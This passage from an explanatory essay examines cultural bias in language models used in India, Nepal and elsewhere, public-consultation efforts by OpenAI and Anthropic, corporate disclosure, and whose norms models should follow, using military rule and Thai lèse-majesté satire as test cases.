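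The writing experiment is closer to ordinary use. In it, 115 Indians wrote short pieces about a favourite food, festival and public figure, and an email asking for leave. Some had no help, while others received suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M. For foods and public figures, 92 per cent of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian, including pizza and Oprah Winfrey. When one participant chose India's Independence Day as a festival, Sarvam-M suggested a barbecue. Telling the model that the user was Indian made all its first suggestions Indian, but the descriptions still read like a tourist brochure, with phrases such as "spices that tell a story".

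Agarwal and colleagues attribute the failure to training data. Several of the Indian developers had machine-translated English example answers into Hindi, so the models learned Hindi sentences with American content. This explanation is plausible, but they did not vary the data to test it. Krutrim-2, which appears to have been trained from scratch in India, also leaned towards American opinion, so training a model from scratch in a local laboratory is not enough to prevent this bias.

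In the PLURAL experiment, by contrast, training on preference data based on Indian surveys moved a copy of Llama closer to Indian values. The two results are compatible if the content of the training examples matters more than their language or where the developer is based. LatamGPT's small gain in regional knowledge after training on regional text also fits this explanation.

In *Assessing the Pedagogical Readiness of Large Language Models as AI Tutors*, Acharya, Bharati and colleagues (2026) cite the Indian study as a warning for schools in Nepal, but a foreign model did well in their own tests. Evaluators who knew the Nepali curriculum judged whether four chatbots used examples that suited local pupils. GPT-4o passed 98 per cent of the time. The Chinese model Kimi K2 passed 80 per cent of the time, and 61 per cent in mathematics for the youngest pupils. Acharya and colleagues call Kimi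 a "regional" model, but its Beijing developers did not design it for Nepal. Some questions mentioned Nepali rupees or the plants of the Terai lowlands, which made a local example easier to find. A chatbot can use local examples, such as momos (Nepali dumplings) to explain interest rates, without reflecting Nepali views on religion or politics.

### Asking the public

People in the Global South could try to influence a foreign model's rules instead of replacing the model. OpenAI tested one way of doing this in *Collective alignment* (2025). It recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, including Mexico, South Africa, Chile, India and Kenya. About a third lived in the United States, and everyone had to read English.

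Without reading the Model Spec, each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, and explained the choices. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreement was over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

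Researchers and a language model turned these disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, after weighing risks that the rankings could not capture, such as mass political persuasion. It did not ask participants whether the proposals expressed what they had meant, and it published no test of whether its models behaved differently afterwards.

For the Global South, the main weakness is the focus on preferences shared across the whole group. If most Kenyans disagreed with most Americans about how a chatbot should discuss religion, there would be no shared preference, so the rule would probably not change. The average of 80 per cent could also hide much lower agreement in one country. OpenAI accepts that no single default will satisfy everyone and has released the data, so other researchers can look for such differences. But with 1,000 people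 spread over 19 countries, many national samples will be too small to reveal much.

Anthropic tried a more direct method in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. They asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. This model showed less social bias than a similar one trained on the company's own principles. Unlike OpenAI's, the experiment measured how public input affected a model's behaviour, but it consulted only Americans.

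The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues, by contrast, regularly ask people in dozens of countries what they hope for and fear from AI, but the project has no power to amend a company's rules. A consultation that combined this reach with the power to amend rules would recruit enough people in each country to compare countries, let them answer in their own languages, and test the model before and after any change.

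### What companies could disclose

Critics want companies to publish their data sources, the guidelines they give raters and the requests they receive from governments. Each disclosure would help answer a question that tests of finished chatbots leave unanswered.

Counts of training documents by country and by outlet would show whether the state-scripted news that Waight and colleagues found in an open dataset is also common in commercial ones. A company could publish these counts without releasing the text, which would reduce the legal and commercial risk. Rater guidelines would show how far a rater in Nairobi can use her own judgment. A list of government requests would help distinguish deliberate censorship from caution that a model learned in training, but it would not include informal requests, such as a minister's phone call, or laws that a company obeys without being asked.

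Local developers are not necessarily more open. In the model card, LatamGPT's developers promised a data catalogue and a technical report "soon", and the agreement with Microsoft does not specify the terms on which others may reuse the model. AI Singapore's model card for SEA-LION is more informative. It names the Qwen model that SEA-LION started from, the larger one it imitated and the set of examples used, so a developer can tell that SEA-LION inherits from Alibaba's model.

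There is little evidence so far that disclosure changes a model's answers, but it has proven useful for diagnosis. Researchers used Olmo's published data and intermediate versions to trace biases through training. Critics cannot count on companies to volunteer this information, since average transparency scores fell between 2024 and 2025. Large customers have more leverage. American agencies can already ask sellers whether they changed a model to comply with another government's rules, and a ministry in Nairobi or Jakarta could write the same question into its contracts. However, a government that has pressured a developer to change a model has little reason to disclose it.

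### Whose norms should a model follow?

A company that consulted widely and disclosed everything would still have to decide what it was aiming for. Agarwal and colleagues treat closeness to national opinion as success, which is reasonable for food, festivals and manners, but military rule is a harder case. In the Pew data, 53 per cent of Indians called it a somewhat good or very good way to govern. A model that endorsed military rule more often would score as better aligned with India, but it would alarm many Indians.

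Researchers have proposed that a model could respect such disagreement by describing the range of views in every answer, adopting whichever view the user asks for, or giving each view as often as it occurs in the population. The last option matches survey results best but suits a chatbot badly. If a model followed the Indian figures, one student might read that military rule is very good, while a classmate who asked the same question might read that it is very bad.

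Satire of the king of Thailand is a harder test, because opinion, national law and human rights law conflict. Thai law punishes insults to the king with 3 to 15 years in prison. But Thailand has also joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The United Nations committee that monitors this treaty considers heads of state legitimate targets of criticism and has expressed concern about *lèse-majesté* laws.

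A company that wanted to match Thai opinion would first have to measure it, and people cannot safely tell a pollster that they want to mock the king. Opinion is clearly divided. The party that won the most seats in the 2023 election had proposed lighter penalties for insulting the monarchy, and the Constitutional Court dissolved it the following year. If a survey found that most Thais disapprove of such satire, a model that followed the majority would refuse to help the minority, the people most likely to ask for it.

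Presenting several views works well when a student asks whether the law should change. The model can set out the royalist case, the case for lighter penalties and the case for abolition. This approach does not help with a request for a satirical limerick, which the model must either write or decline.

Human rights law more clearly favors writing the limerick, perhaps with a warning to the user about Thai law. The objection that this imposes Western values is weaker here because Thailand accepted the treaty and Thais themselves have campaigned against their country's law. A stronger objection is that the treaty allows some limits on speech, such as those protecting reputations or public order, so a company's lawyers would still be interpreting it for people who never chose them. Human rights law also doesn't address whether an essay about Independence Day should mention a barbecue.

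These approaches suit different decisions. Surveys can guide a model's defaults on customs and style, a range of views is fairest on disputed political questions, and human rights law is the best available limit on what a model should refuse. Local developers would find that limit hardest to observe, because a company in Bangkok could be prosecuted if its model produced text mocking the king. A foreign company risks having its service blocked, but if it complies with Thai law, it can limit the refusals to users in Thailand.
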